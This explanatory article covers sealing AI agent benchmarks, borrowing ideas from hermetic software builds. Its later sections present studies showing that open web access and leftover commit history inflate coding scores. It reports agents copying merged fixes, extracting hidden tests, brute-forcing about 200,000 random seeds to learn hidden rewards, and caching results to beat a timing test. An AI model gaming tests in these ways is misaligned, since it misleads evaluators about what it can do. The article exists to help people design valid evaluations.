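# Hermetic environments for testing AI agents: why isolation matters for valid scores, and how to build and check it

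## What a hermetic environment is and how agents are tested

A hermetic environment is one in which a process can read only the inputs that someone declared and fixed beforehand. The term comes from software engineering, where programmers use hermetic builds to turn source code into a working program without drawing on undeclared files from the machine or the internet. The idea also applies to tests of AI agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps by calling tools such as a command line or a browser. An agent that can run commands and reach the internet may find material that the tester did not choose to supply, possibly including the answer.

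### One coding task, from start to score

Many coding tests for agents follow the design of *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which has 2,294 tasks built from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code publicly. A project's files and their history form a repository, and each saved state in that history is a commit. Users report bugs as issues. A programmer with a fix submits it as a pull request, which the maintainers merge if they accept it.

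Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They ran those tests before and after the fix and discarded every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing. Each remaining task is a real bug with a known fix and tests that automatically check whether the bug is gone.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to SWE-bench, explains how to split such a piece of history into patches, which are files that list the lines to add and remove. It compares two consecutive commits, one before the fix and one after. The changes to the test files form the test patch, and all other changes form the gold patch. The gold patch is the reference solution, the known correct answer to the task. In the original SWE-bench, the average issue is 195 words long and the average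 codebase has 438,000 lines, but the average reference solution changes only about 33 lines in one or two files, so much of the work is finding where to make the change.

A tester runs the task with a harness, the program that gives the agent its task and tools, runs it, and passes the result to the grader. The harness resets the repository to the commit before the fix, which gives what *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes as a snapshot of the code from the time of the issue. It places this copy in a sandbox, the container or virtual machine in which the agent's commands run, and sends the issue text to the model. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command that searches the code for a function name. The harness runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output. This exchange repeats until the agent submits its work or hits a limit, which Deng and colleagues set at 50 turns.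 *SWE-agent* (2024) divides the agent's work into locating the faulty lines, editing them, and testing the edit. The full record of messages, tool calls and outputs is called the transcript.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, which lets the model act through tools, from the evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and grades the results. The distinction matters for interpreting scores because each score measures the model and its agent harness together.

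The loop can also give the model access to outside material. Jimenez and colleagues first tested models without a loop. They put the issue and a selection of files into a single prompt and asked for a patch, so the model could not look anything up. Once a model can run commands, anything the sandbox can reach is a possible input. Network traffic that leaves the sandbox is called egress, and testers differ in how much they allow. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, ran each task in a fresh container with networking set to "none". *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of 20 very long programming tasks, required each task's author to state a network policy along with the environment and the reference solution. Blocking egress need not cut off the model. Both benchmarks use an open-source harness called Harbor, whose own agent, Terminus-2, needs only a working shell inside the container.

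The last step is grading. According to the SWE-bench documentation, the grading program prepares a container, applies the agent's patch to the codebase, runs the test suite and decides whether the patch resolves the issue. A task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test succeeds. Fail-to-pass tests are those that failed before the original fix. They usually come from the original pull request, so they are absent from the old commit, and the agent has to work without them. Pass-to-pass tests worked both before and after the original fix, and they catch a patch that fixes one bug but causes another. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

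Testing the reference solution before any agent runs also checks the task and the grader. If the solution fails the tests, one of them is broken. SWE-bench's grading program supports this check by accepting the gold patches, its reference solutions, in place of a model's output. Deng and colleagues ran the reference tests several times per task and dropped any task whose results changed from run to run.

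The design has spread beyond Python bugs. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists versions for Java and other languages, for issues that include images, and for adding new features. Terminal-Bench, whose 89 tasks range from system administration to training models, has the same parts. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a worked solution. The grader often inspects what the agent left in the container, since not every task ends in a patch. For tasks taken from GitHub, the reference solution is a merged pull request in a public repository, so anyone can read it.

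### What makes a build hermetic

A build turns source code into something a computer can run. Its inputs also include a compiler, libraries written by other people, and settings on the machine. The documentation for Bazel, a build tool that Google released to the public, defines a hermetic build system as one that always returns the same output for the same source code and configuration, because it isolates the build from changes to the host (the machine running the build).

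Bazel's developers say a hermetic build has two ingredients, isolation and source identity. For isolation, the build system treats compilers and other tools as source code, fetching its own copies of specific versions and ignoring whatever the host has installed. Source identity relies on hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the contents changes the hash. This makes a hash a more reliable identifier than a version number, which a publisher can move to a different file.

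Docker's *Building best practices* gives an example of the difference. Docker is the most common tool for making containers, and a container usually starts from a base image, a stored set of files that someone else publishes. If a programmer's instructions name the base image `alpine:3.21`, they get the latest release in the 3.21 series. That may be version 3.21.1 on the day of the first build and 3.21.4 three months later. If the new version breaks something, the programmer has no record of which one the earlier build used. Adding the image's hash to the instructions makes Docker use that exact image, even if the publisher later moves the label to another one. However, the programmer then no longer gets security fixes automatically.

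A sandbox may isolate a process only partly. Bazel's *Sandboxing* describes a working directory that holds only the declared inputs of each build step, so that a compiler does not accidentally use an undeclared file. But a process can still read the host's other files through their full paths, and it can use the network unless the user chooses to block it. The sandbox guards against accidents like the one described in *How to keep a Bazel project hermetic?*, by the software consultancy Tweag. On a shared machine, one build could leave behind a file with the same name as a file that another build needed. The second build then used the wrong file and failed in a way that was hard to reproduce. Tweag rates Bazel as less strict than Nix, which imposes hermeticity by design.

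Nix is a package manager, a program that builds and installs other programs. According to NixOS Wiki's *Nix (package manager)*, its sandbox blocks access to files outside Nix's own store, and blocks network access except during steps meant to fetch something. Builds need this exception to get source code, so there has to be a rule for it.

According to Nix's *Advanced Attributes*, a fetch step may use the network only if the programmer has declared the hash of its output in advance. After the download, Nix computes the hash of the output and fails the step if it differs from the declared one. An ordinary build step has no declared output hash, so it gets no network access and works from the files that earlier steps have delivered.

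Under this rule, a fetch step that points at a moving label such as "the latest version" succeeds only while that version matches the hash the programmer wrote down. When the publisher replaces the file, the next fresh download fails with an error, whereas an ordinary build would continue with the new contents without warning. The manual also gives an example of the reverse case, in which the download address for an old release of a small program called GNU Hello moves from one server to another. The programmer updates the address and leaves the hash unchanged, and nothing that depends on the file needs rebuilding, because only the file's contents affect the build.

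Nix's *Content-addressing derivation outputs* calls this arrangement "carefully controlled impurity". A fetch step can do anything on the network, but it can pass only a file whose contents the programmer fixed beforehand to later steps.

### Hermetic, deterministic, reproducible

Writers on builds often conflate three properties. A build is hermetic if it has no undeclared inputs. It is deterministic if nothing inside the process varies by chance. It is reproducible if repeating it gives the same output. Under the usual standard, given in Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions must be able to recreate the output bit for bit.

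A hermetic build can produce different outputs from the same inputs, although Bazel's definition and Zero to Nix's *Hermeticity*, a beginners' guide, both say the outputs are always the same. *Verifying Build Reproducibility*, in Nix's own manual, sets up a build whose single instruction is to write a random number to a file. The build downloads nothing and reads no undeclared file, but the first run writes 8108 and the second writes 30204. The developers of BuildStream, another build tool, openly accept this. They block network access from the build sandbox but leave the operating system's sources of random numbers in place because many tools expect them. They make the people who write the builds responsible for keeping randomness out of the output.

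| Build | Hermetic | Deterministic | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles fixed source code with a fixed compiler | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writes a random number to a file, with no network | Yes | No | No |
| Downloads the latest base image, then compiles | No | Yes | Only until the publisher updates the image |

The problem in the last row is easy to miss. Two runs on the same afternoon will match bit for bit, so a quick repeat won't reveal that the build depends on something outside the programmer's control.

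In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from snapshots of Nix's collection taken between 2017 and 2023, and compared the results with the originals. More than 99% could still be built, some of them years later. Between 69% and 91% were bit-for-bit identical, depending on the snapshot, and the share rose over time. About 15% of the mismatches arose because the build had written the current date into its output. The clock is arguably an undeclared input, which would mean that these builds were never fully hermetic, but in practice build tools restrict access to files and the network and leave the clock readable.

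Agents fall on the random side of this divide because a model's replies vary between runs. The same agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time, even in the same sealed container. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts, which has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row. A reproducible agent test should therefore be expected to give the same distribution of scores when repeated, within sampling error, rather than bit-by-bit identical results. Hermeticity can help by keeping the inputs fixed while the agent's behaviour varies.

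### Task validity and outcome validity

A repeatable score can still be wrong. Validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two conditions. Task validity holds when an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity holds when a pass from the grader means that the agent succeeded. The paper uses these conditions to derive the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build or use agent tests.

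Outcome validity fails when grading is weak. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench with hand-vetted tests. Even so, Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which found that agents could pass 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks with incorrect patches, because the tests missed important cases. They report that this made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

Zhu and colleagues' main example for task validity is τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change, and the grader counts the task as a success if the booking records stay the same. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. The two conditions are not always clearly separate, and the paper presents this flaw as a failure of task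 validity in one place but lists it under the grading checks in another.

The distinction is still useful when an agent finds the answer during the test. Suppose an agent downloads the merged pull request and submits it as its own patch. Every test passes because the bug is fixed, so outcome validity is intact. Task validity fails, because the agent succeeded without showing that it could repair the code. Better tests would not catch this, and sealing the sandbox would not fix a grader that accepts wrong patches.

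Several of the checks under task validity concern the environment. Testers should clear all data left from earlier tasks, isolate the agent fully from the correct answers, and freeze the environment when they release the benchmark rather than rely on websites that keep changing. Freezing the environment is close to what programmers require of a hermetic build. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks and found that seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity. SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming work, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on a file system the agent could write to. The password stopped the agent from reading the tests but not from replacing them, so an agent could substitute tests that always pass and score 100% without doing any of the work.

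A network can break isolation in less obvious ways than by letting an agent visit GitHub. In CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security holes in web applications, one goal is to trick an application into contacting a forbidden server. The agents shared an internal network with that server, so they could contact it themselves, and the grader counted this as a successful attack. After the testers closed this route, success rates fell by 10%.

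Undeclared inputs can also lower a score. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate ordinary desktop software, and 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section had stopped working because the live websites they relied on had changed their layout, addresses or functions. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one leading open-source agent's score by 28 percentage points. Because the 13 broken tasks make up about 28% of the section, that figure is best read as an upper limit.

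## The argument from software builds to benchmark scores

The argument for sealing agent tests treats a benchmark score like the output of a build: it depends on everything that went into the run, including things nobody listed. In symbols,

S = f(M, H, T, E, Wₜ, ε)

Here M is the model, H the harness, T the set of tasks, E the environment inside the sandbox, and Wₜ the part of the outside world the run can reach at time t. The last term, ε, is sampling noise, the chance variation between runs of the same agent.

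The terms other than M can matter a lot. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, a 2026 paper, reports runs of three models on τ-bench under each of the benchmark's four built-in agent harnesses. Changing only the harness moved the same model's reward by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also changed the ranking, with GPT-4o tying Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one harness and coming last under another.

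*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on Wₜ from paired runs. The researchers gave an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash the same web-search questions twice, once with the live web and once with copies of the relevant pages saved when the questions were written. The prompts, tools and step limits were identical. One question asked who, according to Forbes in April 2025, was the richest billionaire from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. With the saved pages, the agent correctly answered Zhang Yiming. On the live web, the top search result was a Wikipedia page with an out-of-date sentence about Zhong Shanshan, and the agent gave that name. Another question depended on the website of an English school, which refused every live request, so the agent ran out of steps. These cases show how a score can fall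 when the agent hasn't changed, but they were hand-picked and the saved pages were chosen to contain the answers, so they don't show how often this happens.

### The premises

1. A score depends on everything the run can read, as well as on the model, the harness and chance.
2. A run with open network access can read the outside world.
3. The outside world changes, and nobody can restore its earlier state unless someone saved the parts that the agent used.
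4. Repeating a measurement means restoring its inputs. Nobody can therefore deliberately repeat an open run that nobody recorded.
5. To credit the models with a difference between two scores, a tester must hold every other input equal or know its effect. Two open, unrecorded runs meet neither condition.
6. If the outside world contains the answer, an agent can pass without the ability that the test is meant to measure.

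The fifth premise is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose model A scores 62 in March and model B scored 58 in January, both with open access and both averaged over enough runs to make sampling noise negligible. Write s(M, W) for the average score of model M when it can reach W. Then

s(A, W_March) − s(B, W_January) = [s(A, W_March) − s(B, W_March)] + [s(B, W_March) − s(B, W_January)]

The first bracket compares the two models on the same version of the web. The second measures how much two months of changes to the web affected B's score. If B would have scored 61 in March, one point of the four-point gap comes from the models and three come from the web. Without a March run of B, there is no way to determine this split. Testing both models on the same afternoon brings the second bracket close to zero, but the first still mixes skill at solving the task with the tendency to look up the answer.

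Testers compare scores from runs that had different outside inputs, sometimes without knowing it. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models at the US standards agency NIST, found that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers ran it without. The benchmark's documentation gave no clear preferred setting, so CAISI learned of the difference only by reading transcripts the others had posted. Benchmarks used in security testing often don't control network access either. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) reports that none of the benchmarks it surveys blocks the network itself. SWE-bench leaves the choice to whoever supplies the agent framework, and SEC-bench, a set of security tasks, uses Docker's default network, which allows outbound traffic.

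An undeclared input does the most damage when other people reuse the result. Bazel saves the outputs of build steps and supplies them to any programmer whose declared inputs match. If an undeclared file affected a saved output, everyone who reuses it gets the wrong file. VirtusLab's *2.3.1 Hermeticity*, a guide to Bazel, describes this as reusing "a guess". Leaderboards are used in much the same way, since most readers accept the published score without running the test themselves.

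### Irreproducible and invalid scores

The first five premises concern whether anyone can repeat or compare a score, and the sixth concerns what the score measures. Problems of these two kinds often occur together, but either can occur alone.

| | Score reflects the intended ability | Score does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside inputs fixed** | Bug repair offline, with the later fix removed from the files | Bug repair offline, with the fix left in the container |
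| **Outside inputs can change** | Open web, with answers that nobody has published | Open web, with the fix in a public repository |

CAISI now aims for the top-left cell by running its coding tests fully offline. SWE-bench's maintainers have also removed later commits from the images they distribute, as Jain notes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article from the coding-tool company Cursor. The score still depends on sound grading.

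*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a SWE-Bench Pro case that belongs in the top-right cell. The task was to repair a connection fault in Ansible, a program for managing servers. The container held a readable copy of the repository with the fix applied, along with the hidden tests. The agent extracted the tests, ran them, and checked that each file it had changed matched the fixed version byte for byte. Cutting the network would not have helped, because the answer was already in the container. Every later run from the same image would offer the same shortcut, so the score would be repeatable but would not measure whether the agent could repair the fault.

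*VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) belongs in the bottom-left cell. It gives an agent a project's code and the identifier of a known security hole in a library that the project uses. The agent must decide whether the hole affects the project. It has to find information about the hole for itself, so the web stays open. Five annotators labelled the 75 cases by hand, at roughly half an hour each, and the labels were not online for the agent to find. Shi and colleagues describe the container as sealed and identical across runs. This is true of the files, but search results can change, so nobody can repeat a whole run exactly. Later scores may also be less valid. The paper links to a public repository for its code and data, and if the labels are there, later agents with web access could read them.

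The bottom-right cell has another SWE-Bench Pro task, this time from the book catalogue OpenLibrary. The task's identifier included the hash of a public commit. The agent copied the project's public repository, searched its history for the fix, and took the finished files. A second run would probably do the same, since public commits rarely change. Repeating the test may therefore not reveal the problem, because the two scores may agree only because both agents copied the same fix.

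None of this requires the agent to act in bad faith. In NIST's account, a solution counts as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood about the rules.

### Where the comparison with builds breaks down

A deterministic build produces identical files each time, but an agent's scores vary between runs, so repeating a test can reproduce only their distribution, which may be wide. Shi and colleagues ran each agent three times on VEX-Bench. On the basic question of whether a project was affected, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 81.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. GPT-5.5 averaged 79.9%, with a standard deviation of 8.0 points. Given that variation, a repeat of the test could rank GPT-5.5 higher without contradicting the first result.

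The model can also change. A Nix user can pin a compiler by its hash, but a tester who calls a company's hosted model usually has only its name. The paper on *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of memory in software agents, notes that its hosted model, GPT-5.5, may be a "mutable alias", a fixed name that the company can point to a different version. The model's behaviour might then change even if the tester keeps the harness fixed. Downloading a model's weights only partly solves this. Zhu, Sun and colleagues cite findings that identical weights and inputs can produce different outputs under different inference engines, the programs that run a model. In a long task, one small difference can change the next command and everything after it. Sealing the sandbox removes Wₜ from the score function, but not these variations in M.

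A more serious difference is that an undeclared file usually affects a build by accident, whereas an agent trying to pass a test may look for one to use as a shortcut. Shao and colleagues constructed a case to examine this. An agent had to learn by trial and error which of several options gave the highest reward. The harness generated the rewards from a fixed random seed, which was visible as a command-line setting. One agent tried about 200,000 seeds until it found the one that reproduced its first observation. It then worked out the hidden rewards and chose the best option every time, scoring 1.0, compared with about 0.4 for a genuine strategy.

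Build engineers fix the seed to make output repeatable, but here the fixed seed gave away the answer. Caching caused a similar problem in another constructed case, where a speed test used the same inputs for its warm-up and its timed run. The agent saved its result during the warm-up, then looked it up in about 0.009 milliseconds during the timed run. Reusing saved results is one of Bazel's main attractions. A sandbox designed to catch a compiler's mistakes may therefore be too weak for an agent, and a test whose inputs are all fixed can still contain a shortcut.

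The last difference is what counts as success. A build succeeds when it produces the file that the source code and instructions specify, but a test score is supposed to predict how an agent will do elsewhere. A sealed sandbox may leave out documentation, package downloads and other things that the agent would have in ordinary use. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for open-ended evaluations partly because engineered environments have limits as agents improve. Copying the build standard without asking what the test represents could produce scores that are very repeatable but not useful.

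### Does open access matter if the agent never misuses it?

One objection is that many runs with internet access are good measurements, even if every premise of the argument is true. Jain, who favours restricting access for tests made from old public bugs, says "the problem is when that access changes what the score means." An agent that goes online to install a package may not have avoided any of the work, and CAISI found that package installation was the most common use of the internet in its tests.

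Shao and colleagues agree that an available shortcut does not invalidate a run in which the agent ignores it. In one task they audited, the agent had to write a fast program for matching records between two tables. The agent could read a folder containing the expected number of matches and a checksum of the answer, but it wrote a genuine program, and they did not count its score as misleading.

But they could reach that verdict only because they had the records. Their audit uses the task specification, the transcript, the submitted work and the grader's output. It asks whether a shortcut existed, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. To measure the effect on the score, they define

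G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score obtained through the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. The second figure has to come from somewhere, such as a rerun with the shortcut removed or a comparable run that never had it. So the evidence needed to defend an open score is largely the evidence that recording and control provide.

Evaluators can't safely assume how often agents will retrieve existing solutions. NIST reports a 0.1% rate of agents obtaining solutions from newer versions of the code on SWE-bench Verified. In Jain's automated audit, 63% of one newer model's successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro had retrieved the fix. The models, benchmarks and methods differ, so these figures don't establish a trend, but they show that the problem can be trivial or large. Evaluators also can't rely much on earlier agents' good record because, as Shao and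 colleagues point out, a stronger agent may use a shortcut that its predecessors didn't.

The reply shows that an open score lacks support until someone examines what happened, not that the score is wrong. This is a weaker conclusion than advocates of sealing sometimes draw, and it also leaves room for recording access instead of blocking it. Transcripts can be enough to show that an agent copied an answer, but they aren't foolproof. Shao and colleagues' automated judge missed 9 of 38 cases that human reviewers had identified as copying from a source. Records are less useful for repeating a run, because a log of web addresses shows where the agent went but not what the pages contained that day.

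### Hermetic builds in practice

Full hermeticity has proved difficult even with tools designed for it. In *On Build Hermeticity in Bazel-based Build Systems*, Zheng, Adams and Hassan (2024) built 70 open-source projects with Bazel and recorded 150 million file operations to determine which files Bazel managed and which came from the host machine. No project had a completely hermetic build. Of the 11,325 packages the builds used, 2,439 came from the host. Files outside Bazel's control made up only about 0.4% of all files involved, so a build can be almost entirely sealed and still have undeclared inputs.

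Many of these inputs were ordinary programs that are easy to overlook. Of the 394 tools that builds took directly from the host, 71.9% were general Linux utilities, such as tar and grep. Default settings also mattered, because few projects changed them. Bazel's standard rules for Python use the host's copy of Python, and only 1 of the 13 projects using those rules had changed this. The rules for Go supply a fixed version by default, and only 1 of the 24 projects using them had switched to the host's copy. Even projects that chose managed tools sometimes still depended on the host. In one, Bazel ran CMake, a program that organises builds, and CMake then called the host's copy of Make.

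Zheng and colleagues counted reads from the host, not changes in the finished software, so these results don't mean that all 70 projects produced unreliable output. Many of the host's tools were also fairly stable. On two popular build services, the tools that projects used directly had a median of between zero and one updates, although the maximum was 17.

This makes a strict pass-or-fail standard look unrealistic for agent tests. A benchmark developer may believe a sandbox is sealed because it appears to be configured that way, just as many Bazel users probably did. The default has to be safe, since most people will keep it, and someone has to check what the run actually accessed. Bazel's documentation suggests one way to check builds, which is to run them in a container with only the source code and a listed set of tools and see what breaks.

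### Standardising everything except the model

The obvious way to compare models is to standardise everything else. Zhu, Sun and colleagues argued for something close to this when they called for a unified evaluation framework in an earlier version of their position paper. In the paper's discussion of the live-web cases, they ask for sources to be frozen or versioned before anyone compares scores across models or dates.

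The current version keeps the demand for shared conditions only when the question is which model performs better. The harness, prompts, memory, tools, environment, grader and budget should then be the same or closely matched. But some testers want to compare complete agents, including the harnesses their developers built. Requiring everyone to use one harness would remove part of what these testers want to measure. Others want to know whether an agent still works when conditions change, and may test it on the live web and on saved copies from several dates, which requires Wₜ to vary.

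This limits the fifth premise. A tester doesn't have to hold every input equal in every study, but does have to say which inputs belong to the thing under test and which may vary. Any other systematic difference makes the comparison unreliable. Zhu, Sun and colleagues compare a model's score under a fixed harness to a wind-tunnel measurement, which is informative about the conditions in the tunnel but doesn't guarantee the same performance elsewhere. They also accept that no reference harness is neutral, since any harness may suit one family of models better than another.

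They answer complaints about realism by arguing that fair comparison doesn't require "universal determinism". Candidates need matched conditions, and paired, repeated runs on the live web can provide some control, though they support different claims from runs on a fixed set of pages. Shared infrastructure doesn't guarantee validity either, because a standardised comparison still measures the wrong thing if every model can read the same leaked answer.

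### The minimum requirement

After these objections, the remaining requirement is to declare, control and check outside inputs, which doesn't necessarily require cutting off the network. Even for builds, VirtusLab treats sandboxing as a way to enforce hermeticity rather than as its definition. Reproducible Builds similarly leaves it to software distributors to specify which features of the build environment matter, and advises them to keep the list short.

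For agents, the declaration will depend on the task. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) rejects a blanket ban where live lookup is part of the work. It recommends an allowlist (a list of the only permitted destinations) for tasks set in a closed environment. For tasks on the live web, it recommends dating the task and logging the sources the agent retrieves.

Stating what an agent can access is useful even when the benchmark doesn't fully control that access. The DreamBench-SWE paper states that the container excludes the answers and hidden tests but has a network connection, which the agent is kept from using only by an instruction in the prompt. The paper claims isolation only for the files, so readers know that the agent could have used the network.

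*FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on setting up software for deployment, comes closer to meeting the full requirement. Its agents need to download packages, so their traffic goes through a logged proxy that permits connections to registries of container images, operating-system packages and programming-language packages. The testers probe the live sandbox to check that the isolation works. They also fix the versions of the base images and rerun the reference solutions before each evaluation to detect changes in the registries. However, the grader's own builds had unrestricted network access, so outside changes could still affect a score after the agent had finished.

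## How much open access changes scores on coding and security tasks

Blocking agents' access to outside material has lowered their scores on coding tests by between 0 and about 21 percentage points. The drop depends on the model, the prompt and exactly what the testers blocked, so no standard correction can convert a score with access into a score without it. The best evidence comes from testing the same model on the same tasks with access (open runs) and without it (sealed runs). Counts of how often agents copied an answer are easier to collect, but they don't measure how much the copying raised the score.

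### Closing the web and the repository's history

Jain tested coding agents at Cursor under two harnesses. The standard harness gave agents web access and kept the repository's history. The strict one deleted the history before the agent started and blocked all network traffic except downloads from listed package registries, the public servers from which programmers install libraries. The tests used two benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. The public set of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in languages other than Python.

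On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. On Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points, Composer 2.5 lost 7.5, and Opus 4.6 again lost less than one.

These drops were large enough to reorder the models. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists for Multilingual, Composer 2.5 ranks ninth under the standard harness and last under the strict one. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rises from 15th to eighth, although its score barely changes (76.33% to 76.06%). Someone choosing between the two by their standard scores would have picked Composer 2.5, even though it scores lower under the strict harness.

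The drop also varied with the effort setting. Opus 4.8 lost 8 to 9 points on Multilingual at its two highest settings and 4 to 5 points at the three lower ones. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost 1.1 to 3.8 points, depending on the setting.

To find out why the scores fell, Jain had another AI agent audit 731 transcripts of Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor received the problem statement and the transcript, but not the result. It judged that Opus 4.8 had found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost word for word in 57% of the runs, and that Opus 4.8 had searched the repository's history for the later commit in 9%. One agent found a copy of a SWE-bench page that showed the hidden tests and the reference solution.

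Sometimes the container prompted the search. One Multilingual task concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the container's copy of jq, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, since Jain recommends tests built from non-public code, such as the company's own CursorBench. But Cursor's own model had the largest fall on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes it less likely that the company designed the comparison to favor itself. A bigger limitation is that the strict harness both closed the web and deleted the commit history, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much each change contributed to the fall. Deleting the whole history also removed older commits, which a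 programmer could legitimately read to understand the code.

### Removing only the later commits

In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of commit history by turning off the internet in every SWE-Bench Pro run and comparing two versions of the containers. The public version still held commits made after the bug report, often including the fix. The sanitised version had the same working files and earlier history, but no later commits. Each model attempted all 731 tasks five times.

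Three of the 13 models in the main comparison dropped noticeably. Opus 4.6 fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 53.67% to 50.01%, and GPT-5.4 from 59.90% to 56.58%. Changes for the other ten ranged from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 1.1, which Gupta and colleagues mostly attribute to ordinary variation between runs.

In a separate test of four open-weight Qwen models, Qwen3-Coder Next had a larger drop of 14.4 points, from 57.75% to 43.39%, without any special instruction to look at the history. Its developer's published score is 44.3%, close to the sanitised result. The other three models changed by less than two points.

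Gupta and colleagues then told the Qwen models to read the history of every file before editing it. With this instruction, Qwen3.6 27B scored 66.81% on the public containers, compared with 51.40% under the ordinary prompt and 49.68% on the sanitised containers. The advantage over the sanitised score grew from 1.7 points to 17.1. Some of that gain may be legitimate, since the instruction also led the agent to read older commits, but the model viewed the fixing commit far more often than before.

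In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found the same fault in the Multilingual containers. The code that built the images had removed later commits from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. They tested eight models on the 300 tasks before and after removing those commits, with the network blocked and the same agent harness, OpenClaw, throughout. Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0.

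Each condition was run only once, so a two-point difference, or six of the 300 tasks, could easily be chance. However, none of the eight models scored higher after the cleanup, which would be unlikely if the later commits had made no difference.

All the comparisons below removed the later commits, but they treated the web differently.

| Comparison | Web access | Fall in score, in points |
|---|---|---|
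| Jain, SWE-Bench Pro | Open, then closed except for packages | Composer 2.5: 20.7; Opus 4.8: 14.1; Opus 4.6: under 1 |
| Jain, Multilingual | Open, then closed except for packages | Opus 4.8: 9.1; Composer 2.5: 7.5; Opus 4.7: 4.3; Opus 4.6: 0.3 |
| Gupta and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro | Closed throughout | Qwen3-Coder Next: 14.4; Opus 4.6: 6.9; Sonnet 4.6: 3.7; GPT-5.4: 3.3 |
| Zheng, Han and colleagues, Multilingual | Closed throughout | Opus 4.7: 8.0; Kimi 2.6: 5.0; Qwen 3.6-flash: 2.0 |

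(Jain's Multilingual figures are for the maximum effort setting where the model has one.)

### Conflicting results for Opus 4.6

On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.6 lost less than one point in Jain's test and 6.87 points in the test by Gupta and colleagues. Jain's test should have produced at least as large a drop, because it removed access to both the web and the later commits, while the agent in the other test never had the web and lost only the commits. The results for Opus 4.7 on Multilingual show the same conflict, with a fall of 4.3 points in Jain's test and 8.0 in the other, though single runs can't establish a difference of that size.

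Chance is unlikely to explain the conflicting results for Opus 4.6. On the public containers, the model solved 57.45% of tasks on an average attempt and 63.10% in at least one of two attempts, which implies that about 11% of tasks changed result between two attempts under identical conditions. With that much variation, the gap between one open run and one sealed run over 731 tasks would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 1.2 points. Even if Jain ran each condition only once, chance would rarely hide a fall of six or seven points.

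The prompts are a more plausible cause. Gupta and colleagues told the agent to explore the repository, reproduce the bug, fix it with minimal changes and consider edge cases, but didn't mention the repository's history. Jain doesn't print Cursor's prompt, but notes that the size of the gap depends on it, and that the model tried to retrieve answers more often when prompted to work without stopping. The experiment with Qwen3.6 27B shows that a prompt can change the gap by about 15 points, more than enough to account for the disagreement.

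The harnesses also differ in ways that affect scores. Opus 4.8 scored 73.0% in Cursor's strict harness but 68.48% in Gupta and colleagues' harness, even though it could still read the later commits there. The tools and limits that produced this difference could also change how often a model looks through the commit history.

The two studies' images may also have held different commits, which neither study checks. Jain says that Cursor's images predated SWE-bench's removal of later commits, and the audit found Opus 4.8 reading such commits, so at least some of the history was available. Cursor's strict harness also left package registries open, and a registry may carry a newer version of the project with the bug already fixed. If Opus 4.6 read such a version during the sealed runs, its sealed score would be too high and the gap too small. Jain doesn't report this happening.

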